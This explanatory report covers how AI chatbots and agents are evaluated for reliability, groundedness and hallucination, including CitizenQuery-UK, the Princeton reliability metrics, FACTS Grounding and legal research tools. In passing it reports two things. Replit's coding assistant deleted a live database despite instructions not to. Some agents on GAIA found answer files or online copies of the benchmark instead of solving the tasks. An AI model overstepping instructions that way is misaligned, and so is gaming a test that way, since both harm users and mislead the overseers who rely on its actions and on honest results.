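A chatbot's answers can also vary in quality from one question to the next, which is easy to confuse with variation between runs of the same question. CitizenQuery-UK measures variation across questions. Majithia and colleagues built this benchmark at the Open Data Institute with US partners. It contains 22,066 questions that people might ask about government services, each with a reference answer. A language model wrote the questions and answers from 2,781 pages of the government's website, gov.uk, and imitated the style of questions on public forums such as Reddit.

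The 11 models had to answer without being given the pages, so the test measures factual accuracy rather than groundedness. Seven of them answered 7,355 questions each, and four OpenAI models answered a sample of 500. The score for each answer combines two fractions. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that the reference answer supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference answer, up to a maximum of 1. The final score is

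F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If six of an answer's ten claims are supported and the reference answer contains eight facts, precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and the score is 0.67. A true claim that is missing from the reference answer counts as unsupported, so a correct answer can get a low score.

Average scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.87, but every model did much worse on some questions than on others. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest average, 0.87, and a median of 0.92. ChatGPT 5.2 had a higher median, 0.96, but a lower average, 0.81, because more of its answers were very poor. Its scores had a standard deviation of 0.33, compared with 0.18 for Claude.

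Some of the poor answers could have cost people money. The Open Data Institute reports that Llama 3.1 8B incorrectly listed a court order as essential for adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. Qwen3-32B's answer to a pregnant woman was that she could get the Sure Start grant in Scotland. The models almost never declined to answer, so users had little warning of which answers to doubt.

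The Open Data Institute summarizes the findings by calling AI models "inconsistent and hard to rely upon". The spread of scores is better evidence that the models are hard to rely upon than that they are inconsistent. Each model answered each question only once with a given set of instructions, so the results can't show whether Qwen3-32B would repeat its mistake about the grant if asked again. Majithia and colleagues set the temperature to zero to make the output repeatable, but the Feynman experiment shows that this setting doesn't guarantee identical answers.

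A single run would also hide the difference between the two imaginary agents that both averaged 80%. Suppose they are now chatbots answering questions, so that A always fails on the same fifth and B fails at random. If each correct answer scores 1 and each wrong one 0, the variance of the scores has two parts:

total variance = variance between the questions' average scores + average variance between runs of the same question

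The total is 0.16 for both chatbots. All of it comes from differences between questions for A, and from differences between runs for B. After one run through a long list of questions, their results would look the same. A second run would tell them apart, because A would get the same questions right and wrong again, while B would switch between right and wrong on about 32% of them.

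## The Princeton study: measuring reliability apart from accuracy

Running a chatbot a second time can show how consistent it is, but not whether it can handle a reworded question, identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong, or avoid doing damage when it fails. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University built twelve metrics to measure these four properties separately from accuracy, which they define as the average share of tasks an agent completes. They took the four categories from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where engineers care about how a system fails as well as how often.

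| Dimension | What it covers | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task go the same way | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, use of resources |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes when conditions change | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
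| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | Compliance, severity of harm |

Pan and colleagues adopt the same four dimensions and add two more, recoverability and governability, for agents that act on outside systems or keep memories.

The engineering definition of reliability requires agreement on what counts as failure and a known range of demands. Neither exists yet for AI agents, which may encounter any web page or request and may reach the right result by breaking a rule. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton therefore offer their metrics as a working substitute until someone can define both.

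### Outcome consistency

If p is the share of runs in which an agent completes a task, then

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

Four successes in five runs give a p of 0.8 and a score of 0.6², or 0.36. Three successes in five score only 0.04. Five failures in five score 1, the same as five successes, because the metric measures agreement between runs regardless of whether they succeed. The score for a benchmark is the average over its tasks.

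Of the two imaginary agents that average 80%, the one that always solves the same tasks scores 1, and the one with an 80% chance on every attempt has a true score of 0.36. In a test with five runs per task, the second agent would score about 0.49 on average, because a few runs often agree by luck. An agent with a 50% chance on every attempt would average 0.20, although its true score is zero.

The formula uses only whether each attempt succeeded or failed, so it can miss inconsistency that users would notice. In 2024, New York City's chatbot for businesses gave ten journalists different answers to the same question, all of them wrong. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that low outcome consistency would have revealed this problem. But ten failures in ten attempts score 1 for outcome consistency, so a tester would have to compare the content of the answers to find the problem.

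The other three consistency metrics describe how the agent worked. Two compare successful runs, one by the mix of actions the agent took and the other by the order of those actions. An agent that sometimes charges a customer's card before checking the stock and sometimes afterwards would score well on the first and worse on the second. The third measures how much the cost, time and number of actions vary between runs.

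### The formula that went wrong

The preprint of February 2026 used a different formula for outcome consistency:

1 − sample variance / (p(1 − p))

The variance measures how much the results differ between runs. The sample variance estimates the spread in a larger population, and for K pass-or-fail runs it equals p(1 − p) × K/(K − 1). With five runs, the fraction is therefore 1.25 whenever the runs disagree. The formula then gives −0.25, which the software raised to zero, so a task with four successes in five runs got the same score as a task with two.

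The metric had ended up as simply the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench still showed these scores in March 2026. One agent with 78.5% accuracy scored 0.50 because its runs agreed on 13 of the 26 tasks.

Four readers spotted the mistake, and the final paper acknowledges them. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard, attributes the mistake to the sample variance and describes switching to the variance of the observed runs. That change alone would not have fixed the formula, because the variance of the observed runs is exactly p(1 − p). Dividing it by p(1 − p) would give 1, and every task with mixed results would still score zero. The corrected formula works because it divides by 0.25 instead, the largest variance that pass-or-fail results can have.

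This second change lets accuracy affect the score again, which dividing by p(1 − p) was meant to prevent. Under the corrected formula, an agent with 50% accuracy can score anywhere from 0 to 1, but one with 95% accuracy can't have a true score below 0.81.

### Robustness to rewording

Prompt robustness compares accuracy before and after someone rewords the instructions:

prompt robustness = accuracy with reworded instructions / accuracy with the original ones, up to a maximum of 1

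If rewording cuts an agent's accuracy from 80% to 68%, the score is 68/80, or 0.85. A fall from 20% to 17% gives the same score. The metrics for tool faults and changed data formats use the same ratio.

Because the ratio uses averages, changes in opposite directions can cancel out. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to solve, but also solve ten it used to fail, the score is still 1, even though 20 customers would get a different result.

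### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Rabanser and colleagues measured predictability by asking each agent, after each task, to rate its confidence in its own solution from 0 to 100. Suppose an agent handles ten refunds with these results:

| Stated confidence | Refunds | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. The tester sorts the tasks into groups by confidence (the Princeton study uses ten groups) and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of tasks in each group. Here the agent was 90% confident about refunds that succeeded 80% of the time, and 60% confident about refunds that succeeded 40% of the time. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, so the error is 0.15 and the calibration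 score is 1 − 0.15, or 0.85.

Discrimination is the ability to tell successes from failures. The tester pairs every success with every failure and calculates the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence, counting ties as half. Statisticians call this share the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. The success had the higher confidence in 12 of them and tied in ten, so the score is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

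An agent could be perfectly calibrated and still have no discrimination. If it had stated 60% confidence for all ten refunds, its confidence would have matched its 60% success rate, but its discrimination would have been 0.5, so the shop could have predicted how many refunds would fail but not which ones. An agent with good discrimination and poor calibration might be more useful, because the shop could let it handle the cases it was most confident about and send the rest to staff.

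The Brier score combines both qualities. It takes the difference between the stated confidence and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, and squares it:

Brier score = 1 − average of (confidence − result)²

A success at 90% confidence adds only 0.01 to the penalty, while a failure at 90% adds 0.81. The penalties for the ten refunds add up to 2.25, so the score is 1 − 0.225, or 0.775. The agent that stated 60% every time would score 0.76, almost as much. A buyer who saw only the Brier scores would hardly notice that only the first agent could pick out its likely failures.

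### Safety as a separate score

Two agents can fail equally often but do very different amounts of harm. In July 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. A test that measured only success rate would count that deletion and a badly named folder as one failure each.

Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge to find rule violations and rate their severity. Low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1, and each task counts only its worst violation. The safety score is then

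safety = 1 − share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations

Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page shows that the model committed violations in 64% of τ-bench tasks, with an average severity of 0.70, which gives it a safety score of 0.55. The model completed only 20.5% of the tasks but scored 0.98 for robustness, because it failed about as often under normal conditions as under abnormal ones.

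The overall reliability score leaves safety out, so that good results elsewhere can't hide rare but serious violations.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

The final study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. It used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. It also used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out the 24 with known faults. The dashboard gives the two benchmarks equal weight, so one airline task counts as much as about six GAIA tasks.

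Each agent attempted every task five times, with the temperature at zero where it could be set. Users can't set it for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, so those models ran at their default settings.

For the robustness tests, GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. Software also caused faults in 20% of tool calls and, in a separate test, changed the format of data such as dates and field names.

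The paraphrases were meant to keep the same meaning, but they may differ in difficulty. For one sample question, the agent must find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One paraphrase already mentions France and Paris, so the agent only has to look up the population.

The agents could also find some of GAIA's answers without solving the tasks. While preparing the final version, the team closed three routes:

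- The folder for each task contained a file with the correct answer. The team removed the answer from the file.
- The paths of attached files included the name GAIA, which could tell an agent which benchmark it was taking. The team changed the paths.
- Copies of the benchmark were available online, and some agents went straight to one of them. The team blocked the common sites that host it.

The team also fixed faults that had hindered agents, such as missing software that made them fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. Closing the routes would tend to lower accuracy and fixing the faults would tend to raise it, so GAIA scores from the preprint and the final version aren't comparable.

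### What the tests found

Outcome consistency was low in the preprint, partly because of the faulty formula. It remains uneven after the correction, ranging from 0.55 to 0.87 on the dashboard. Agents tended to choose a similar mix of actions on each run but varied the order, and they used very different amounts of computing on repeated runs of the same GAIA question.

Calibration improved markedly in newer models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination, however, generally improved only on τ-bench and stagnated or got worse on GAIA. The most accurate agent on the dashboard completed 80% of its tasks but scored only 0.54 for discrimination, barely better than guessing, because it was almost as confident when it failed as when it succeeded.

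Agents were less robust to reworded instructions than to technical faults. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, prompt robustness ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, while 12 of the 15 agents scored at least 0.99 for tool faults. On τ-bench, most of the leading models handled rewording well. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline task leaves few valid actions, whereas a small misreading of a GAIA question can lead an agent to run the wrong search.

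*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) also found that wording affects agents' performance. On 20 tasks such as booking meetings and flights, the success rate of agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when the instructions included paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections.

The high scores for tool faults are weak evidence of how agents would cope with a serious outage, because the test was mild. In Rabanser and colleagues' published pseudocode, the software that causes a fault then retries the call itself, up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. At a 20% fault rate, only about 2% of calls therefore fail for good (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). *Claw-Eval* (2026) used harsher faults, with up to 60% of calls returning an error or a delay. The share of tasks that agents solved at least once in three attempts hardly changed, but the share they solved all three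 times fell sharply. Even the most resilient model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved only 56.5% of tasks on all three attempts at the highest fault rate.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. According to Princeton University's *Key Findings*, larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. However, some of the small models' consistency comes from failing every time. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.84 for outcome consistency on GAIA, level with the three highest-ranked agents, but it answered only 12.9% of the questions correctly. An agent with the same accuracy that succeeded at random would score about 0.64 in a five-run test, so low accuracy alone is enough to produce much of Haiku's score.

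Temperature settings may also have made the smaller models more consistent. Most of them ran at temperature zero, while the reasoning models ran at their default settings, which probably allow more variation. Many of the newer models are reasoning models, so this difference could also hide some progress in consistency over time.

### Has reliability really lagged behind?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of rapid gains in capability. On the dashboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, and the overall reliability score from 0.69 to 0.87.

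Reliability still lags behind accuracy, but by much less, when each gain is measured as a share of the possible improvement. The least reliable agent was only 0.31 short of a perfect score, and the best overall score was 0.18 higher, which closes 58% of that gap. The best accuracy was 63 percentage points above the lowest, 16.7%, which closes 76% of the gap to 100%.

The make-up of the score matters more. Princeton University's *Methodology* page defines it as the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score standing for predictability. The agents at the bottom and top of the ranking compare as follows:

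| Part of the score | Lowest-ranked agent | Highest-ranked agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Predictability (Brier score) | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.41 |

Robustness had little room to rise because even the lowest-ranked agent scored close to the maximum. This limits the overall improvement and makes the headline finding look stronger than it is. A harder fault test would leave more room for improvement, but it might also show that there hasn't been any.

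The Brier score accounts for about three-quarters of the difference between the two agents, and it can rise even if an agent gets no better at judging its own work. An agent that states 90% confidence after every task would score 0.35 if it succeeded 20% of the time and 0.83 if it succeeded 80% of the time, though in both cases its confidence carries no information about which tasks it got right. This increase is slightly larger than the one in the table.

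The calibration score has the same weakness. The imaginary agent's calibration would rise from 0.30 to 0.90 only because its success rate had risen to match its confidence. Some of the improvement in real models must have another cause, since agents with similar accuracy on GAIA have very different calibration scores. One with 68.5% accuracy scored 0.97, while another with 73.3% scored 0.76.

As a result, the overall score is more closely tied to accuracy than its purpose suggests. Across the 15 agents on the dashboard, the correlation between the two is about 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The relationship is weaker on GAIA alone, where two agents with accuracies of 25.7% and 76.2% both have an overall score of 0.82.

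Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall score, and it falls before it rises as agents improve. An agent that nearly always fails is consistent. When it begins to solve some tasks some of the time, its consistency falls, and it becomes consistent again only when it solves most tasks every time. The dashboard results fit this pattern, with outcome consistency of 0.80 for the agent with 17% accuracy, 0.55 for one with 50% and 0.85 for the one with 80%. An agent that usually fails can therefore have a similar consistency score to one that usually succeeds. Pass^k would distinguish them because it counts only repeated success.

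Discrimination, an agent's ability to recognise its own failures, provides better evidence that reliability has lagged, because a higher success rate doesn't automatically raise it. The dashboard's discrimination scores range only from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate agent is tied for the lowest. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 also gives an overall score of 0.89 on τ-bench but only 0.79 on GAIA's open-ended tasks, where the model was no more reliable than its predecessor. The case for a lag is therefore strongest for discrimination and open-ended tasks.

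Reliability may still be improving quickly, even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan calculated in *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, that agents would reach perfect reliability in three years if the trend continued in a straight line. They don't expect it to, because they think going from 90% to 99% is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. They chose their metrics before running the experiments, so they did not pick them to produce a flat trend, but they call their findings tentative.

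The models in the study are also no longer the latest. Princeton University had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8 when it updated the dashboard with Opus 4.7. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduced Claude Opus 5 as an upgrade to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5. OpenAI has followed GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. If the team tests these newer models, their discrimination scores will be more informative than their overall scores, which could rise from better accuracy alone.

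### Would a capable enough agent need these metrics?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that until accuracy is perfect, two agents with the same accuracy can still fail in very different ways. They are answering the objection to their framework that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. They accept that an agent that completed every task would be perfectly consistent and could state full confidence every time without being wrong. But they point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as agents improve.

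*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) supports this reply with tests on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers. Accuracy had become too high to separate the best agents. The study ran each of five OpenAI agents, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, five more times to measure consistency, calibration and discrimination. It concludes that such measures keep a benchmark useful after accuracy no longer separates agents.

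The reply is stronger for some metrics than for others. At 99% accuracy, an agent's true outcome consistency can't be below 0.96, so measuring it would add little. But the same agent could be unable to identify the 1% of tasks it had failed, or could do serious harm in those cases. Its accuracy could also fall sharply when users phrased their requests differently.

Rabanser and colleagues also say in their post that an autonomous agent in a high-stakes job would need to succeed 99.9% to 99.999% of the time before unpredictable failures stopped mattering. For the shop with 1,000 refunds a day, that is between one failure a day and one every hundred days.

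### When consistency is unwelcome

A second objection is that people don't always want consistency. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time wouldn't be very useful, and an agent that tries different approaches may find a better one. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users of the framework can change the weight of each dimension or leave some out. They also point out that how reliable a system needs to be depends on who checks its work. A coding assistant that fails unpredictably on one task in ten can still be useful if a programmer reviews its suggestions, but nobody reviews the decisions of an agent that issues refunds on its own.

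Outcome consistency, as the formula defines it, allows for the variety in the brainstorming example. A tool that gives ten different lists of good ideas has succeeded ten times and scores 1. Variety conflicts with consistency only under the metrics that compare the agent's actions, or if a tester requires the same text from every run.

Letting users choose the weights makes the overall ranking less meaningful. A company that cared most about handling customers' varied wording might choose the agent with the highest prompt robustness on the dashboard, 0.96, but that agent ranks seventh overall and completes only half of its tasks.

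## FACTS Grounding: checking an answer against a supplied document

Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, built the FACTS Grounding benchmark to test whether an answer agrees with a supplied document, which none of the twelve metrics in the Princeton study checks. Each task supplies a document and a request, and the answer must use only the document. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, which DeepMind launched in December 2024. A year later, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the current version, with the same 1,719 tasks but different judges.

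### From document to score

In one task, the document is a study of pregnancies that compares women aged 40 and over with women aged 25 to 35. The user asks for a summary of the outcomes for three kinds of complications, and an instruction tells the model not to use any outside knowledge. The test then works like this:

1. The model receives the instruction, the document and the request, and writes a long answer.
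2. Model judges decide whether the answer addresses the request. If it doesn't, it fails, even if every word of it is true.
3. Two judges, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5, each decide whether the document supports every claim that needs support. A single unsupported claim is enough to fail the answer.
4. Each judge's score is the percentage of answers that pass, and the final score is the average of the two.

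The documents average 2,500 tokens, and the longest has 32,000, or roughly 20,000 words. About half concern medicine or law, according to Google DeepMind's launch announcement, *FACTS Grounding* (2024). The people who wrote the requests avoided anything that needed creativity, mathematics or expert knowledge. A failure therefore usually means the model misread the document or added something to it. The test provides little evidence about harder work with documents, such as calculating a total from a financial report.

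The documents come from the web, so the models may have seen them in training. Jacovi and colleagues argue that the test is still useful because the requests are new. The model also has to follow the document even where it conflicts with what the model learned in training.

### Splitting an answer into claims

Testers usually measure groundedness by splitting an answer into claims, as CitizenQuery-UK does, and reporting the share that the source supports. Jacovi and colleagues published instructions for a judge to check an answer sentence by sentence. The judge labels each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or, for greetings and opinions, not in need of support. The judge must also copy out the passage that supports or contradicts the sentence.

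A judge model catches far more ungrounded answers when it checks each sentence separately. When GPT-4o gave one verdict on a whole answer, it passed 94% of the answers that human raters had found ungrounded. When it checked the same answers sentence by sentence, it passed 32% of them, but it also wrongly failed 17% of the grounded answers, up from 1%.

Suppose a shop's returns page has four numbered parts. Customers can return goods within 30 days (part 1), the shop refunds the card that they used (part 2), the money arrives within five working days (part 3), and customers pay for return postage (part 4). Someone asks how to return a kettle, and the assistant's answer contains five claims:

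| Claim | Compared with the page | Part that the assistant cites |
|---|---|---|
| You have 30 days to return the kettle | Supported | 1 |
| The refund goes to the card you paid with | Supported | 2 |
| The money arrives within five working days | Supported | 2 |
| Return postage is free | Contradicted | 4 |
| Our branches also accept returns | Absent, but true | None |

The score depends on what the tester does with the claim about branches:

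| Rule for a true claim that is absent from the page | Supported share | All-or-nothing grade | All-or-nothing grade if the postage claim were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as an error | 3/5 = 60% | Fail | Fail |
| Leave it out of the count | 3/4 = 75% | Fail | Pass |
| Accept it, because nothing contradicts it | 4/5 = 80% | Fail | Pass |

FACTS Grounding counts such a claim as an error, even though the customer would probably like to know about the branches. This strict rule means the judge needs only the document to check an answer. If the judge accepted true claims from elsewhere, it would need a way to verify them, and the test would then measure factual accuracy as well as groundedness.

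All-or-nothing grading suits a reader who will act on the whole answer, because one false statement about postage can cost them money even if the other four claims are correct. However, it penalises long answers. If each claim has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with five claims passes 77% of the time and one with 20 claims passes 36% of the time. Grading by the supported share instead rewards padding. The assistant could add five obvious statements from the returns page and raise its score from 60% to 80% without correcting the error about postage.

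Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a page from an independent testing firm, also describes a compromise, used in the firm's legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA. A piece of work gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, judged against the source documents, but a trivial error doesn't necessarily fail it.

### Are the citations right?

Products that draw on many pages often cite them, and testers use two measures to check the citations:

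citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

citation recall = claims that their own citations support / all claims that need support

The assistant's answer about the kettle has four citations. The citations for the 30-day limit and the card support their claims, but the other two don't, so citation precision is 2/4, or 50%. Two of the five claims have a supporting citation, so citation recall is 2/5, or 40%.

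Recall is lower than the supported share of 60% because the assistant gave the wrong citation for the claim about five working days. Part 3 of the page supports the claim, but the assistant cited part 2, which contains nothing about timing. Correcting the citation would raise precision to 75% and recall to 60%.

Either measure alone is easy to inflate. If the assistant kept only its citation for the 30-day limit, precision would be 100% and recall 20%. If it cited all four parts of the page for every claim, recall would rise to 60%, but precision would be 15% because only three of the 20 citations would support their claims.

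FACTS Grounding doesn't score citations, because each answer can draw on only one document. Citations matter more in legal research tools and news assistants, where experts have checked them by hand.

### Answers that avoid the question

An evasive answer can be fully grounded. In an example from Jacovi and colleagues, the user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the answer is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The company's financial report supports that sentence, so the supported share is 100%, even though the answer names no specific reason.

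The check in step 2 is meant to catch such answers. In the original test, it lowered models' scores by 1% to 5%, enough to move Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. The check was deliberately lenient, since an answer failed only if all three original judges agreed that it didn't address the request.

Individually, the judges weren't very good at this check. On 450 answers that people had also assessed, each judge's verdict matched the human one 67% to 70% of the time. A judge that always gave the more common verdict would have scored about 67%, because that verdict was twice as common as the other.

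A yes-or-no check also can't measure partial omissions. If the report gave five reasons for the fall in revenue and the answer mentioned three, the answer would probably pass. To catch the missing two, a tester needs a list of the facts a good answer should contain, like the one in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*. Google DeepMind uses such lists in a related test of questions about images. Scoring omissions separately helps there because Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essential facts more often than GPT-5 (68% of answers against 60%) but avoided contradictions less often (59% against 65%). Cheng and colleagues count an answer as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and avoids contradictions.

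### How often the judges agree with people

Cheng and colleagues chose the current judges by comparing several models with human raters on 320 answers. The raters found 252 of these answers grounded and 68 ungrounded. The published percentages correspond to the following counts, with the three original judges included for comparison:

| Judge | Ungrounded answers caught (of 68) | Grounded answers wrongly failed (of 252) | Agreement with raters |
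|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (current) | 46 | 69 | 71.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (current) | 33 | 42 | 75.9% |
| GPT-4o (original) | 20 | 29 | 75.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 19 | 54 | 67.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (original) | 10 | 3 | 80.9% |

Overall agreement with the raters is a poor measure of a judge here. A judge that passed every answer would have agreed with them 78.8% of the time, more often than either of the current judges, without catching any ungrounded answers. Cheng and colleagues therefore used macro F1, which averages the F1 score for grounded answers and the F1 score for ungrounded ones, so a judge can't do well by ignoring the rarer kind.

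The current judges catch many more ungrounded answers than the original three did, but they still make a lot of mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed more than half of the ungrounded answers, and the raters had accepted 69 of the 115 answers that GPT-5 rejected.

These mistakes narrow the range of scores. Averaged over the two judges, a grounded answer had a 78% chance of passing and an ungrounded one had a 42% chance. If those rates applied to every model, scores would range from about 42% for a model whose answers were all ungrounded to about 78% for one whose answers were all grounded. Increasing the share of grounded answers by ten percentage points would raise a model's score by less than four points.

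The rates probably differ between models, since OpenAI's o4 mini scored only 29.3% on the full test. Failures in step 2 may explain part of that low score. A score of 74% still doesn't mean that 26% of a model's answers contain unsupported claims. Some of the disagreements may also be the raters' mistakes, because people can differ over what a passage supports. Outsiders can't check this because the 320 answers are private.

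Judges may also favour their own answers. In the original test, models rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average than those of other models, and Google DeepMind uses judges from more than one company to reduce this bias. Both current judges compete in the ranking, and neither is from Anthropic. If the bias is still about the same size, one biased judge out of two would shift a score by less than two points, so it can't explain much of the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, beat Claude 4.5 Opus by 12 points.

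### Scores and the wider suite

At launch in 2024, Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental came first with 83.6%. Later models scored higher on the original version, and LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* page lists a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8%. Under the new judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 74.2%, though this was the highest score among the 15 models that Cheng and colleagues tested. The tasks were the same, so most of the drop probably comes from the stricter judging.

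The most recent leader on record is GPT-5.2, with 76.2% in March 2026, according to the newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest* (The Aggregate Digest, 2026). If the estimated ceiling of 78% is roughly right, this version of the test leaves little room to separate the best models. The score predates Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, which are among the leading models at the end of 2026.

FACTS Grounding is now one of four tests in the FACTS Benchmark Suite. The other three cover questions about images, questions that require a web search, and trivia questions that the model must answer from memory, such as who played harmonica on the theme tune of *The Rockford Files*. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) explains that the overall score is the average of the four test scores, and that Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, runs the tests and keeps part of each test private.

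The average hides large differences between groundedness and memory, as some of the December 2025 results show:

| Model | Grounding | Trivia from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered far fewer questions correctly from memory than o3 did, but it was almost twice as likely to pass the grounding test. It would have been the better choice for an assistant that answers from a shop's policy pages.

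Newer models weren't always more grounded. Gemini 3 Pro scored five points lower than its predecessor, and GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points lower than GPT-5. The margins of error are about two points, so chance is unlikely to explain these drops. A company that upgrades the model behind a document assistant should therefore test groundedness again.

### Why a guessing rate doesn't measure groundedness

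Many published "hallucination rates" come from tests that supply no document at all. Artificial Analysis runs one of the best known, AA-Omniscience, which asks factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page describes a first version with 6,000 questions, and in October 2026 the firm removed those that had become too easy. It defines the rate as

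hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

The rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that most tests encourage guessing, because they reward right answers and don't penalise wrong ones. Its own net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so declining a question doesn't lower the score.

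In autumn 2026, the rates for leading models ranged from 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon and for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort, to 59%, for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The 59% figure comes from the firm's November post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

The formula for the hallucination rate leaves out every question the model got right, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy in December, 79%, and a net score of 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Dividing that by the 21% it didn't get right gives a hallucination rate of about 57%. This was one of the higher rates on the test, although at most 21% of the model's attempted answers were wrong or partly wrong.

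A low rate is good only if the model also answers enough questions to be useful, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' December results, at 8%.

Other companies use the same term for other measures. When OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, its announcement gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, and the company lowered the published figure to 2% within hours, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). The November figure of 59% is for a later version of Astra, but such a large gap suggests the two companies were measuring different things.

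Like CitizenQuery-UK, AA-Omniscience gives the model no source, so it measures factual accuracy and whether the model admits when it doesn't know, not groundedness. The assistant's claim that the shop's branches accept returns would count as correct in this kind of test but as an error in FACTS Grounding.

The two qualities are also nearly unrelated in practice. The trivia results from Cheng and colleagues include how often each model declined to answer, so the same formula gives an approximate guessing rate for all 15 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 both had a rate of about 95%, but scored 74.2% and 36.2% for grounding. GPT-5 mini had by far the lowest rate, about 20%, and a middling grounding score of 58.3%. Across the 15 models, the correlation between guessing rate and grounding score is about −0.1.

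## Experts check the sources: legal research tools and news assistants

FACTS Grounding supplies the right document with every task. Commercial products usually have to find their own documents, which may be genuine but outdated or irrelevant. Spotting these problems often takes professional knowledge, so in two large studies, legal experts and journalists checked products' answers by hand.

### Testing "hallucination-free" legal research

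LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters dominate legal research in the United States. In late 2023 and early 2024, both launched chatbots that search the companies' legal databases before answering. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested these claims.

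The researchers assembled 202 questions and registered them in advance, so that they couldn't pick questions after seeing which the products got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam practice papers. Another 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption. One of the 22 asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would have reached someone's solar panels.

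In spring 2024, the team pasted each question into Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. They also put the questions to GPT-4 without a search tool. Legal experts then decided whether each answer was correct and, if so, whether its sources supported its key claims. The two decisions together gave one of three labels:

| Label | Meaning |
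|---|---|
| Accurate | Correct, with valid sources for the key claims |
| Hallucinated | Contains a false statement, or cites a source that doesn't support the claim |
| Incomplete | No real answer, or a correct answer without sources |

All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but none came close to zero:

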